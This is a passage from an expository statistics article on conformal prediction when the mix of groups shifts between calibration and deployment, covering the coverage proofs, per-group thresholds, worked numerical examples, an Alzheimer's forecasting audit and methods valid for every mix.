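# Conformal prediction when the mix of groups changes and group labels are missing

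## What conformal prediction guarantees and what it assumes

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that expresses the uncertainty in a model's prediction as a set of answers, which contains the true answer with a probability the user chooses beforehand. For example, an image classifier returns a short list of species instead of one, and a model that forecasts blood pressure returns an interval instead of a single reading. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) trace the method to work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues in the late 1990s, and its "split" version, which needs less computation, to a 2002 paper by Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues.

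The guarantee holds for any model, however inaccurate, and any data distribution, provided that new cases come from the same population as the labelled cases used to set up the method. Many populations consist of groups, such as the patients of different hospitals, each with its own fixed distribution of inputs and answers. The mix is the proportions in which the groups occur, written λ for the population in which the model is used. Under subpopulation shift, the mix changes but the distribution within each group does not, and the guarantee can fail. Correcting for this is much harder if the group of each case has not been recorded. All the corrections build on the ordinary method, which assumes that the population has not changed.

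### The procedure

Let α be the error rate the user will tolerate, such as 0.1 for 90% target coverage. Split conformal prediction takes four steps.

1. Fit a model on a training set, and leave it alone from then on.
2. Take n further labelled cases, the calibration set, and give each one a score: a number for how badly its true answer fits its input according to the model. Higher is worse.
3. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
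4. For a new input, compute the score of every candidate answer, and put each answer that scores at or below the threshold into the prediction set.

The score can be any function of input and answer. For classification a common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to the class:

s(x, y) = 1 − p̂(y | x)

A true class to which the model gave probability 0.95 scores 0.05, and one to which it gave 0.02 scores 0.98. With a threshold of q, the prediction set holds every class whose probability is at least 1 − q. For regression, where the answer is a number, the standard choice is the absolute residual, the distance between the answer and the model's prediction:

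s(x, y) = |y − f̂(x)|

The prediction set is then the interval from f̂(x) − q to f̂(x) + q. It has the same width for every input, which is a poor fit when some inputs are much noisier than others. Dividing the residual by an estimate of the local noise gives intervals that widen where the noise is large.

A bad score makes the prediction sets less useful but doesn't affect their validity. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that if the scores were random noise, the sets would be random samples of the possible answers, just large enough to reach the target coverage. They also warn that the classification score above gives the smallest sets on average, but that these sets tend to cover hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often.

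### Why the guarantee holds

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer. The proof that coverage is at least 1 − α uses only the ranking of the scores. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores, q the threshold, and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the test case at its true answer. We can't compute Sₙ₊₁ at prediction time because the true answer is unknown, but the proof only requires that it exists. We assume for now that k is at most n and that no two scores tie.

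1. The true answer enters the prediction set exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q. This is the definition of the set.
2. Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n+1 scores. Adding the test score to the list cannot raise the k-th smallest value, so a test score at or below the pooled cut-off is also at or below q. A test score above the pooled cut-off is not among the k smallest, so striking it out leaves the cut-off where it was, and the test score exceeds q as well.
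3. The n+1 scores are exchangeable, so Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to occupy each of the n+1 places in the sorted list. Each place has probability 1/(n+1).
4. The coverage is therefore k/(n+1), which is at least 1 − α because k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up.

Rounding up adds less than 1/(n+1) to the coverage, so without ties the coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n+1). Ties can only increase it.

Only step 3 uses exchangeability, the property that reordering the calibration and test cases does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution (i.i.d. data) are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a finite pool, as when someone shuffles a file of patient records, calibrates on some and tests on the rest. Step 3 becomes false when the test score is more likely than a calibration score to land near the top of the list, which happens when the new mix has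 more cases from a hard group.

The same line explains why the calibration cases must stay out of training. A model usually overfits its training data, so training cases score lower than new ones, and a threshold taken from them is too low. Full conformal prediction, an older method that needs more computation, avoids the split by retraining the model for each candidate answer with the test case included. A subtler mistake, which Angelopoulos and colleagues set as an exercise, is to compare two finished models on the calibration set, keep the one with the smaller error, and then calibrate it on the same cases. The proof no longer applies because the model was chosen using the calibration cases but not the test case.

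### Ninety-nine calibration cases

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, (n+1)(1−α) = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. The test score is equally likely to take any of 100 ranks, 90 of which lead to coverage, so the coverage is exactly 90%.

Suppose the 90th smallest score of an image classifier is 0.83. The set then contains every class with a probability of at least 0.17. For a photograph to which the model assigns fox squirrel 0.55, grey squirrel 0.25 and marten 0.12, the set is {fox squirrel, grey squirrel}. If one class has a probability of 0.95, the set contains only that class. If the model spreads its probability evenly over ten classes, none reaches 0.17 and the set is empty, which counts as a miss. For a regression model whose 90th smallest residual is 4.2 mmHg, every interval is the prediction plus or minus 4.2 mmHg.

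The "+1" in the formula matters when n is small. With 100 calibration cases, the plain 90% quantile is the 90th smallest score. By the rank argument, this gives coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%. The corrected rank is ⌈101 × 0.9⌉ = 91, which gives coverage of 91/101, or 90.1%.

With very few calibration cases, the correction makes the prediction set contain every possible answer. For n = 8 and a 90% target, the formula gives rank ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there are only eight scores, so by convention the threshold is set to infinity. Even the highest calibration score would be too low a threshold, because the test score is the largest of the nine with probability 1/9, which leaves coverage of only 88.9%. With n = 9, using the highest score as the threshold gives 90% coverage. In general, the calibration set needs at least 1/α − 1 cases, which is 9 for a 90% target, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

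### Average coverage and the calibration set in hand

The probability in the proof is over the random draws of both the calibration set and the test case, so it describes the average result over many repetitions, each with new calibration data. But a user calibrates once and then applies one fixed threshold to thousands of cases. The long-run share of those cases that the sets cover depends on the calibration set the user happened to draw.

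If the data are i.i.d. and the scores have a continuous distribution, this realised coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n+1−k, whatever the model and the data. To see why, let F(t) be the probability that a new case scores at or below t, so that the realised coverage is F(q). Applying F to the n scores turns them into independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1, and F(q) is the k-th smallest of these, which has this Beta distribution. Its mean is k/(n+1), the coverage from the rank proof. For a 90% target, the spread is as follows.

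| Calibration cases | Rank k | Realised coverage | Mean | Standard deviation | Middle 90% of calibration draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 | Beta(46, 5) | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 82.6% to 96.0% |
| 100 | 91 | Beta(91, 10) | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 84.8% to 94.5% |
| 1,000 | 901 | Beta(901, 100) | 90.0% | 0.9 points | 88.4% to 91.5% |

With 100 calibration cases, about 45% of calibration draws give a realised coverage below 90%. This is consistent with the guarantee, which applies only to the mean coverage across draws. The spread in realised coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so ten times as much calibration data reduces it by a factor of a little over three. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, finds the same scale for the uncorrected quantile, with realised coverage within roughly √(α(1−α)/n) of the target. He also shows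 that no method can improve on that rate.

A user who wants assurance about the one threshold in use can set it at a higher score in the sorted list, which makes the prediction sets larger. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe running the same procedure at a stricter level, chosen using the Beta distribution so that realised coverage falls below 1 − α with only a small probability δ. For δ = 5% and a 90% target, this means taking the 96th smallest of 100 scores instead of the 91st, or the 916th of 1,000 instead of the 901st.

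This reading of coverage requires a stronger assumption than the average one. Exchangeability was enough for the rank proof, but the Beta distribution requires the cases to be independent draws from one distribution. Without independence, the distribution of calibration scores may not approach the true distribution of scores as n grows. When scores can tie, the Beta distribution is still a pessimistic bound on coverage.

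### Coverage at every input is out of reach

Both readings so far average over test cases. This is called marginal coverage, and it does not guarantee coverage within any particular part of the population. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, using intervals that are right 95% of the time. The intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still be right 95% of the time overall, as long as they were right more often than that for older patients.

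Ideally, coverage would be at least 1 − α at every individual input, such as a patient with an exact age, history and set of symptoms. When inputs are continuous, meaning that no exact input value has a positive probability of occurring, no useful method can achieve this without assumptions about the distribution. Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved results to this effect. In Angelopoulos and colleagues' version, any method that achieves this coverage for all distributions must include each candidate answer, however implausible, with probability at least 1 − α at every input. When the answer is a real number, the prediction set then has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α.

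A procedure does equally well if it ignores the data and outputs all possible answers with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise. The theorem's bound applies to every distribution with continuous inputs, including smooth ones, so it rules out a method that gives wide sets only for badly behaved distributions and narrow sets for the rest. This is because the calibration data almost surely contain no second case with the same input, so they cannot exclude a strange spike at that point.

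*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still starts from this impossibility and looks for weaker properties. One option is to assume that the distribution is smooth, but the resulting guarantees hold only as the sample size goes to infinity. Another is to require coverage within groups large enough to have many members in the calibration set. It matters that these groups are named in advance, because guaranteeing coverage for every possible group above a given size is nearly as hard as guaranteeing it at every input.

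### Calibration by known group

Group-conditional coverage means coverage of at least 1 − α within each group. When every case has a group label, Mondrian conformal prediction guarantees this by computing a separate threshold for each group. For a group with n_g calibration cases, the threshold is the ⌈(n_g+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of their scores. Each new case uses its own group's threshold. The proof applies the earlier rank argument within each group, where the test score is equally likely to take any of n_g + 1 ranks.

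Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, show the difference between average coverage and coverage within each group, using a US survey of medical expenditure with 9,640 non-white and 6,016 white respondents. A neural network predicted how much each person used medical services, and the target coverage was 90%. With one pooled threshold rule, intervals around the network's point predictions covered 92.0% of the non-white group and 87.1% of the white group. Average coverage was 90%, as the marginal guarantee requires, but the groups differed by about five points. Calibrating each group separately brought coverage to 90.4% and 90.2%, respectively.

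Pooled calibration gave everyone intervals of length 2.907 on the study's logarithmic scale. Calibrating each group separately shortened the intervals to 2.738 for the non-white group and lengthened them to 3.150 for the white group, whose outcomes the network predicted less well. The average length, weighted by group size, was about 2.90, so equalizing coverage barely changed the overall width. A single network trained on everyone and then calibrated separately for each group gave slightly shorter intervals than a separate network for each group.

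A better score alone can close much of the gap. When Romano and colleagues built the intervals from estimated quantiles of the outcome, which adapt to the noise at each input, pooled calibration gave coverage of 90.5% and 89.4% in the two groups. This result comes from one dataset, and no theorem guarantees it for the separate groups.

Per-group coverage also disposes of subpopulation shift. Write c_g for the coverage within group g and λ_g for the share of group g among the test cases. The overall coverage is

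λ₁c₁ + λ₂c₂ + … + λ_G c_G

The shares add up to one, so if every c_g is at least 1 − α, the weighted sum is also at least 1 − α, whatever the shares are. Nobody needs to know the new mix or notice that it has changed. The calibration set can have an unrepresentative mix too, so whoever collects it can deliberately oversample a rare group. The argument does need the distribution within each group to stay the same, because the rank proof compares a test case with past cases from its own group. If that distribution changes, the group's threshold is out of date and the guarantee no longer holds.

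However, each group needs its own calibration cases, so finer groups make the guarantee more specific but the threshold for each group less certain. A group with 5% of a calibration set of 1,000 has 50 cases, so its coverage has a standard deviation of 4.1 points around the target (first row of the table), compared with 0.9 for the pooled threshold. A group with eight cases gets an infinite threshold at the 90% level, which is valid but useless.

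Groups can also be defined by the answer being predicted. For example, to guarantee 90% coverage for every true class, the procedure sets a threshold for each class using the calibration cases that belong to it, then includes each candidate class whose score passes its own threshold. The test case's true class doesn't need to be known, because the procedure tries every candidate.

For groups such as hospitals or ethnicities, the method needs the group label of every calibration case to compute the thresholds, and of every test case to choose which threshold to apply. Romano and colleagues note that their procedure works only where someone has collected this information, and that the law sometimes forbids decision-makers to know or use it.

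## How a change in the mix of groups breaks the guarantee

Without group labels, the obvious fallback is a single threshold for everybody, computed from the pooled calibration scores. It gives the target coverage in any population with the same mix of groups as the calibration set, but coverage can be above or below the target when the mix differs. The error depends on how far the group shares have moved and how unequally the threshold covers the groups.

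### Coverage under a new mix

Suppose there are K groups, and let P_k be the joint distribution of inputs and answers in group k (from here on, k numbers the groups). Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, define subpopulation shift by writing both populations as mixtures of the same K distributions:

P_cal = π₁P₁ + … + π_K P_K

P_test = λ₁P₁ + … + λ_K P_K

The shares π describe the calibration set, and the shares λ describe the test population. The distribution P_k of each group k is the same in both. A group in the calibration set may be absent from the test population, but every group in the test population must appear in the calibration set, because otherwise there are no scores for that group to learn from.

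The same shift has other names. Matsuno (2025), in *Source Component Shift Adaptation via Offline Decomposition and Online Mixing Approach*, uses the older term "source component shift" and gives the example of several factories that supply a product in varying proportions. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, call it "latent subgroup shift" when the groups are unobserved.

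Let F_k(q) be the probability that a case from group k scores at or below q at its true answer. Since the score function and P_k stay the same, so does F_k. A test case comes from group k with probability λ_k, and its prediction set then contains the true answer with probability F_k(q). Adding up over the groups gives

coverage = λ₁F₁(q) + … + λ_K F_K(q)

This is the weighted sum from the discussion of per-group thresholds, except that all groups now share one q. With a large calibration set, the pooled threshold is the q at which the same sum, with π in place of λ, equals 1 − α. Subtracting one sum from the other gives the error:

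coverage − (1 − α) = (λ₁ − π₁)F₁(q) + … + (λ_K − π_K)F_K(q)

For two groups, A and B, it simplifies to a product:

coverage − (1 − α) = (λ_B − π_B) × (F_B(q) − F_A(q))

The first factor is the growth in B's share, and the second is the gap in coverage between the groups. If either is zero, the shift does not change overall coverage. Coverage falls below the target when the mix shifts towards the group with lower coverage, and rises above it when the mix shifts the other way. Coverage above the target still meets the guarantee, but the prediction sets are larger than necessary. With three or more groups, gains and losses in coverage can also cancel out.

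A change in the mix doesn't affect overall coverage if the groups have equal coverage at the threshold, even if their scores differ elsewhere. Because only coverage at the threshold matters, the same shift can lower overall coverage at one threshold and raise it at another. Suppose A's scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and those of another group, C, are uniform between 0.4 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 covers 50% of A and 25% of C, so a larger share of C lowers overall coverage. A threshold of 0.9 covers 90% of A and all of C, so the same change raises it.

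Overall coverage is a weighted average of the group coverages, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them whatever the new mix. In the medical expenditure survey that Romano and colleagues used, one pooled rule covered 92.0% of one group and 87.1% of the other, so the worst change in the mix would lower coverage by about three points. With the better score, the group coverages were 90.5% and 89.4%, and the worst change would lower coverage by less than one point.

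### A worked example

Let the scores of group A be uniform between 0 and 1 and those of group B uniform between 0 and 2, as when a model's errors are twice as large for B. The calibration set is 90% A and 10% B, and α = 0.1. Up to q = 1, the threshold covers a share q of group A and q/2 of group B, so the pooled threshold solves

0.9 × q + 0.1 × q/2 = 0.95q = 0.9

which gives q = 0.947. This covers 94.7% of A and 47.4% of B, and the average in the calibration mix is 90%, as it should be. If the test population is half A and half B, coverage is (94.7% + 47.4%)/2 = 71.1%. The user expects one miss in ten and gets almost three.

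The right threshold for the 50/50 mix has to be above 1, since q = 1 covers all of A but only half of B, or 75% overall. Beyond that point only B contributes further coverage, and the equation becomes

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × q/2 = 0.9

with the solution q = 1.6. Other mixes work out as follows.

| Share of B in the test population | Coverage with the old threshold, 0.947 | Threshold that gives 90% | Its coverage of A | Its coverage of B |
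|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.7% | 0.900 | 90.0% | 45.0% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 0.947 | 94.7% | 47.4% |
| 20% | 85.3% | 1.000 | 100% | 50.0% |
| 50% | 71.1% | 1.600 | 100% | 80.0% |
| 100% | 47.4% | 1.800 | 100% | 90.0% |

More calibration data from the old mix does not help. With 1,000 calibration cases, coverage in the 50/50 population is about 71%, with a standard deviation of only about three quarters of a percentage point across calibration draws. With unlimited data, it is exactly 71.1%. A test on held-out cases from the old population would not reveal the problem either, because coverage there is 90%.

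If the scores are absolute residuals, every interval is 2q wide, so correcting the threshold q from 0.947 to 1.6 widens all intervals from 1.89 to 3.2. Separate thresholds of 0.9 for A and 1.8 for B would give an average width of 2.7 in the 50/50 population and cover 90% of each group, whereas the single threshold of 1.6 covers 90% on average but only 80% of B. If the mix has not changed, a threshold of 1.6 gives 98% coverage, and the extra width is unnecessary.

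### How large the effect is in practice

The groups in the example differ a lot, but real shifts can be much milder. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *CS-WCP*, studied language models that grade other models' answers, using prediction sets for whether each graded answer is correct. They constructed 336 shifts in the mix of three groups of cases, such as from 60/20/20 to 20/60/20. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 95.4% coverage but fell below 90% in 44 of the shifts.

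The change in mix did not cause all 44 of those shortfalls. Weighting the calibration cases by the true group shares removes the effect of the change, but 27 shifts still fell below 90%. Raising the target to 92.5%, with no correction for the mix, left 16 below 90%. A modest safety margin can therefore absorb a modest shift. In the worked example, though, the target would have to be 98%, a margin of eight points, and nobody could choose that figure without knowing how the mix had changed.

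### Other kinds of shift

Most published corrections assume either covariate shift or label shift. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) defines both by what stays constant, and subpopulation shift can be defined the same way.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | how often each input occurs, p(x) | the answers for a given input, p(y \| x) |
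| Label shift | how often each answer occurs, p(y) | the inputs for a given answer, p(x \| y) |
| Subpopulation shift | how often each group occurs, λ | inputs and answers within each group, P_k |
| Change inside a group | P_k itself | nothing, without further assumptions |

Label shift is a special case of subpopulation shift in which cases are grouped by their true answer. Podkopaev and Ramdas give the example of a diagnostic model during a pandemic, when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. In a simulation with three classes, they changed the class shares from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%. Ordinary conformal prediction then missed its coverage target. Weighting each calibration case by the ratio of its class's new share to its old share restored coverage.

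A change in the mix can also be a covariate shift, if the group is one of the model's inputs. Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, imagine a study of a city's students in which some schools are more willing to take part than others. Every student's school is known, and the study samples at random within each school, so the sample differs from the city only in how often each school occurs. The correction weights each student from school k in proportion to λ_k/π_k, where λ_k is the school's share of the city's students and π_k is its share of the sample.

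If the group is not an input, the relation between input and answer usually changes along with the mix. Consider a set of symptoms that is equally common among the patients of hospitals A and B, but indicates a certain disease in 10% of cases at A and 60% at B. In a population that is 90% A, a patient with these symptoms has the disease with probability 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%. In a 50/50 population the figure is 35%. Nothing has changed at either hospital, but p(y | x) has more than doubled. Matsuno writes the general rule as

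p(y | x) = r₁(x)p₁(y | x) + … + r_K(x)p_K(y | x)

where r_k(x) is the probability that a case with input x belongs to group k:

r_k(x) = λ_k p_k(x) / (λ₁p₁(x) + … + λ_K p_K(x))

Every r_k depends on the shares λ, so changing them changes p(y | x) unless the input reveals the group or the relation between input and answer is the same in every group. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) distinguishes groups that share this relation from groups that do not. When they share it, a change in the mix is an ordinary covariate shift.

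The usual correction for covariate shift can fail when the mix of groups changes, because it weights each calibration case by how much more common its input has become. In the worked example, suppose A and B have the same distribution of inputs. Then no input has become more or less common, so every weight is 1, the threshold stays at 0.947, and coverage stays at 71.1%. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out that a prediction model has a similar problem if it assumes covariate shift when a hidden group has changed in frequency, because more data can't remove the resulting error. In the hospital case, that error is 20 percentage points, the difference between 15% and 35%. Assuming label shift is also wrong in general, since patients with the same disease may present differently at the two hospitals.

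*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) includes simulated aircraft engines, divided between source and target populations by fault type. Fault type is not an input to the model, so the benchmark does not class this as a pure covariate shift.

### When the groups themselves change

Correcting for the mix does not help if the distribution inside a group changes. In *The dashboard says “perfect”*, Ahmed, Rahaman and colleagues (2026) trained detectors of network attacks on traffic from 2017 and tested them on traffic from 2018, then did the reverse. They set a separate threshold for each class of traffic, which would have kept coverage at 90% or more if only the mix of these classes had changed. But coverage fell to between 14.5% and 38.0% for their unadapted tree-based model, because attacks within the classes had changed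 too. For example, the denial-of-service traffic came from one attack tool in 2017 and included a different one in 2018.

Shihab and Afrin subtract two penalties from the guaranteed coverage. The first measures how far the test inputs differ from what a change in the mix alone would produce. The second measures how far the answers for a given input differ from those in the calibration population. Both use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the inputs within the groups have shifted by 0.05 on this scale and nothing else has changed, the guaranteed coverage drops by five percentage points.

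Unlabelled test inputs cannot put an upper limit on these penalties, so the assumption that the groups are unchanged has to come from knowledge of the application. Labelled test cases can reveal a violation, which is one reason to keep checking coverage in live use. The assumption can't simply be dropped, either. For yes-or-no questions, Shihab and Afrin prove that a method with 90% coverage under every possible change in the answers must include at least 1.8 of the two answers on average, so it returns both answers most of the time.

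The language-model experiments include 336 shifts between real tasks, where both the mix and the contents of the groups could change. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 88.2% on average and fell below 90% in 128 shifts. Estimating the new mix and reweighting raised the average to 95.1%, but 59 shifts remained below 90%. With the same correction, 28 of the constructed shifts were below 90%. The prediction sets also grew to an average of 1.84 of the two possible answers.

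### An audit of Alzheimer's predictions

The coverage formula needs F_k(q) for each group, which has to be measured for a real model. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured it for models that forecast the course of Alzheimer's disease. The mix of groups did not change in their study, but the group coverages they report determine how a change in the mix would affect overall coverage.

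Zhong and colleagues used data from two long-running patient studies: 400 people from ADNI, with 26 measurements of brain pathology and cognition, and 658 from OASIS-3, with seven. A model used a single first visit to forecast all the measurements 12, 24 and 48 months later. A prediction band counted as correct only if it contained every measurement the patient had at the later visit. They tested two forecasting models at two coverage targets, 90% and 95%. They also divided the patients by nine attributes, such as genetic risk, age, sex, education and severity of symptoms. For each attribute, they chose one group to examine before looking at coverage, picking the highest-risk group if the attribute could be ranked by risk. OASIS-3 lacked one attribute, so there were 17 groups across the two studies and 68 combinations of group, model and target.

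The table shows five of the ADNI groups for one of the models. APOE4 is a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. CDR-SB is a dementia rating where higher scores are worse, and MMSE is a cognitive test where lower scores are worse.

| Group | Test visits | Pooled, target 90% | Per group, target 90% | Pooled, target 95% | Per group, target 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 277 | 90.6% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 93.5% |
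| Aged 80 or over | 103 | 85.4% | 89.3% | 97.1% | 92.2% |
| Two copies of APOE4 | 45 | 86.7% | 55.6% | 95.6% | 57.8% |
| MMSE below 24 | 45 | 88.9% | 71.1% | 95.6% | 66.7% |
| CDR-SB above 4 | 40 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 87.5% | 72.5% |

With a pooled threshold, coverage for groups at high genetic or clinical risk was 6.1 percentage points below the target on average (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9). Coverage for groups defined by sex, age, education or race was on target on average, but some of these groups, such as patients over 80, fell short. If a clinic saw only patients with a CDR-SB above 4, and they resembled those in the study, the coverage formula predicts that a band with a 90% target would have 82.5% coverage. That figure is uncertain because it comes from only 40 visits. The band was correct for 33 of them, and 36 would have met the target.

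According to the abstract, pooled thresholds led to under-coverage in 57 of the 68 combinations (84%). That cannot be right, because the failure rate in the detailed results was 44% for pooled thresholds and 71% for separate ones. The 57 probably includes every combination where at least one of the two methods failed.

Zhong and colleagues trace the failures to two mechanisms, one for each method. Separate thresholds fail when a group has too few calibration cases. By the rank argument, the threshold for a very small group should be infinite, but an infinite band is useless to a doctor, so they used the group's highest score instead. With n calibration cases, coverage is then n/(n+1), or 50% for one case and 75% for three. The 45 visits by patients with two copies of APOE4 were spread over three forecasting horizons, and each calibration set held fewer than a fifth of the patients, so each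 threshold for this group was based on about three cases. The low figures in the table therefore result from replacing the infinite threshold and do not contradict the guarantee for per-group calibration.

Leaving out the "+1" correction causes a milder shortfall. *KMM-CP* (2026) defines its per-group thresholds without it, so with a 90% target, coverage for a group with 50 calibration points is 88.2%.

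Pooled thresholds fail when a group's errors have a heavier tail, meaning that large errors are more common in that group than in the whole population. In the worked example, group B needs a threshold of 1.8 but gets 0.947. Across 90 larger groups in the audit, coverage fell as the ratio of the group's own threshold to the pooled one rose (correlation −0.83). More calibration data does not correct the undercoverage. When Zhong and colleagues enlarged the pooled calibration set, coverage of patients with a CDR-SB above 4 fell from 82.5% to 75.0%.

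A heavy tail can cause a very high miss rate only in a small group. A pooled threshold with α = 0.1 misses 10% of all cases, and at worst all of those misses fall in one group. A group that makes up half the population would then have a miss rate of at most 20%, but the threshold could miss every case in a group that makes up a tenth. The groups most at risk under a pooled threshold are therefore also the ones with too few cases to set their own threshold.

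To repair both failures, Zhong and colleagues gave each group its own threshold but combined calibration scores from nine of their ten data splits. This raised the typical number of calibration cases per threshold from about 17 to 78. They scored each patient with a model that had not trained on that patient, and they never let a group's threshold fall below the pooled one. Coverage for patients with a CDR-SB above 4 rose to 90.0% and 95.0% at the two targets, with bands 2.1 and 1.6 times as wide as the reference pooled band. Across all groups examined, the repair met the target in 91% of combinations, at a median width of 1.2 times the reference.

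The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. Reusing the data in this way guarantees overall coverage of only about 1 − 2α, or 80% for a 90% target, minus a further term for the limited number of splits. The repair also does not help patients who are in two high-risk groups at once when only a dozen or so of them are available for calibration.

### Which procedure fits the available information

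The repair also requires knowing every patient's group, both in calibration and at prediction time. When some of these labels are missing, the choice of procedure depends on which group information is available. The last column of the table gives the thresholds for the worked example with a 50/50 test population.

| Group labels in calibration | Group label of the test case | Test mix | Batch of unlabelled test inputs | Procedure | Threshold in the example |
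|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | A separate threshold for each group | 0.9 for A, 1.8 for B |
| Yes | No | Known | Not needed | One threshold from calibration scores reweighted to the test mix, as in Bhattacharyya and Barber | 1.6 |
| Yes | No | Unknown | Yes | Estimate the mix from the batch, then reweight | Near 1.6 if the estimate is good |
| Yes | No | Unknown | No | The union of all groups' prediction sets, valid for every mix, as in Yang and Jin | 1.8 |
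| Yes | No | Unknown | Not needed | A group classifier that adjusts the threshold to each input; validity depends on the classifier | Between 0.9 and 1.8 |
| No | No | Unknown | Optional | Weight calibration cases by their similarity to the test input, or learn groups from the data | Depends on the inputs |

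## Prediction sets that hold for every possible mix

Suppose the calibration cases have group labels, the test cases have none, and nobody knows the new mix. Overall coverage can fall as low as that of the worst-covered group but no lower, so a method is valid for every mix exactly when it is valid within each group. Several procedures achieve this without estimating the mix or guessing each test case's group, so a bad estimate can't invalidate their guarantees, but their prediction sets are larger.

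### The largest threshold

The simplest procedure has three steps.

1. Divide the calibration set by group.
2. Compute each group's own threshold q_k from its n_k calibration cases, as in Mondrian conformal prediction.
3. Apply the largest of these thresholds, q_max, to every test case.

A test case from group k has a score at or below q_k with probability at least 1 − α. Since q_max is never smaller than q_k, using q_max as the threshold gives every group, and therefore every mix, coverage of at least 1 − α. As with separate thresholds, this guarantee holds only while the distribution within each group stays the same.

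In the running example, the group thresholds are 0.9 for A and 1.8 for B, so every test case gets 1.8. This covers all of A and 90% of B, so overall coverage is 95% in a 50/50 population and 99% in the original 90/10 mix. If the scores are absolute residuals, every interval is 3.6 wide. If the mix were known to be 50/50, a width of 3.2 would be enough, so not knowing the mix makes the intervals an eighth wider. If the mix were known to be unchanged, a width of 1.89 would be enough. But no single threshold below 1.8 guarantees 90% coverage for every mix, because the population might consist only of B.

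When a group has too few calibration cases, its threshold is infinite. Using the largest threshold for everyone then makes every group's prediction sets useless, whereas with separate thresholds only the small group's sets would be.

Having many groups also makes the sets bigger, because the largest estimated threshold is partly high by chance. Suppose ten groups all have scores uniform between 0 and 1, with 99 calibration cases each. The right threshold for 90% coverage is 0.9, but the largest of the ten estimates averages about 0.94, so coverage is about 94% in every group. Pooling groups known to have similar scores avoids this excess.

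### The union of the groups' sets

Thresholds are comparable only if all groups use the same score. If each hospital has its own model, a score of 2 at one may mean something different from a score of 2 at another. In that case, one can build a prediction set from each group's model and calibration cases, and return the union of these sets. For a case from group k, the true answer lies in group k's set with probability at least 1 − α, and the union contains that set, so the previous proof still applies. When the groups share a score, their sets are nested and the union is the set with the largest threshold.

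Yang and Jin express the union through p-values and call the method max-p aggregation. The p-value of a candidate answer y in group k measures how unusual its score would be there:

p_k(y) = (1 + number of group k's calibration scores at or above s_k(x, y)) / (n_k + 1)

If 14 of group k's 99 calibration cases score at least as high as candidate y, then p_k(y) = 15/100 = 0.15. Group k's prediction set contains the candidates with a p-value above α. Max-p aggregation keeps a candidate if its largest p-value across the groups is above α. It therefore excludes a candidate only when every group's prediction set excludes it.

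The union can be larger than necessary. Suppose that, for some input, the answers in each group follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 in group 1 and mean 2 in group 2. The shortest 90% intervals for the two groups run from −1.64 to 1.64 and from 0.36 to 3.64. Their union is 5.29 wide and covers 95% of each group, because each group's interval also covers part of the other group's tail. An interval from −1.28 to 3.28 is 4.57 wide and covers exactly 90% of each group.

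### A score designed for all groups at once

Multi-Distribution Conformal Prediction (MDCP), the main method in Yang and Jin's paper, reduces this waste by learning a score that takes all the groups into account. It starts from the optimisation problem of finding, for each input x, the smallest set C(x) that contains the answer with probability at least 1 − α in every group.

Let f_k(y | x) be the density of answer y in group k, or its probability if the answers are classes. The solution gives each group a weight w_k(x) ≥ 0, which acts as the price of coverage in that group. Adding an answer to the set costs one unit of size and buys f_k(y | x) units of coverage in group k. The answer is worth including when the total value exceeds the cost:

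h(x, y) = w₁(x)f₁(y | x) + … + w_K(x)f_K(y | x) > 1

The right weights maximise

(1 − α)(w₁(x) + … + w_K(x)) − ∫ max(h(x, y) − 1, 0) dy

with a sum in place of the integral for classes. At the optimum, a group with a positive weight has coverage of exactly 1 − α, and a group with more coverage than it needs has a weight of zero. At least one weight is always positive, so the best set never exceeds the target in all groups at once. (With classes, hitting the target exactly may require including a borderline answer at random.) In the example with two normal distributions, both weights are about 5.7, and the rule h > 1 gives the interval from −1.28 to 3.28.

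Nobody knows the true densities, and no useful method can guarantee coverage at every single input. Yang and Jin therefore use the optimisation only to design the score, and leave the guarantee to calibration:

1. On the training data, fit a model of the answers for each group, and one for all groups together.
2. Learn the weights as flexible functions of the input by maximising an estimate of the expression above, averaged over the training data.
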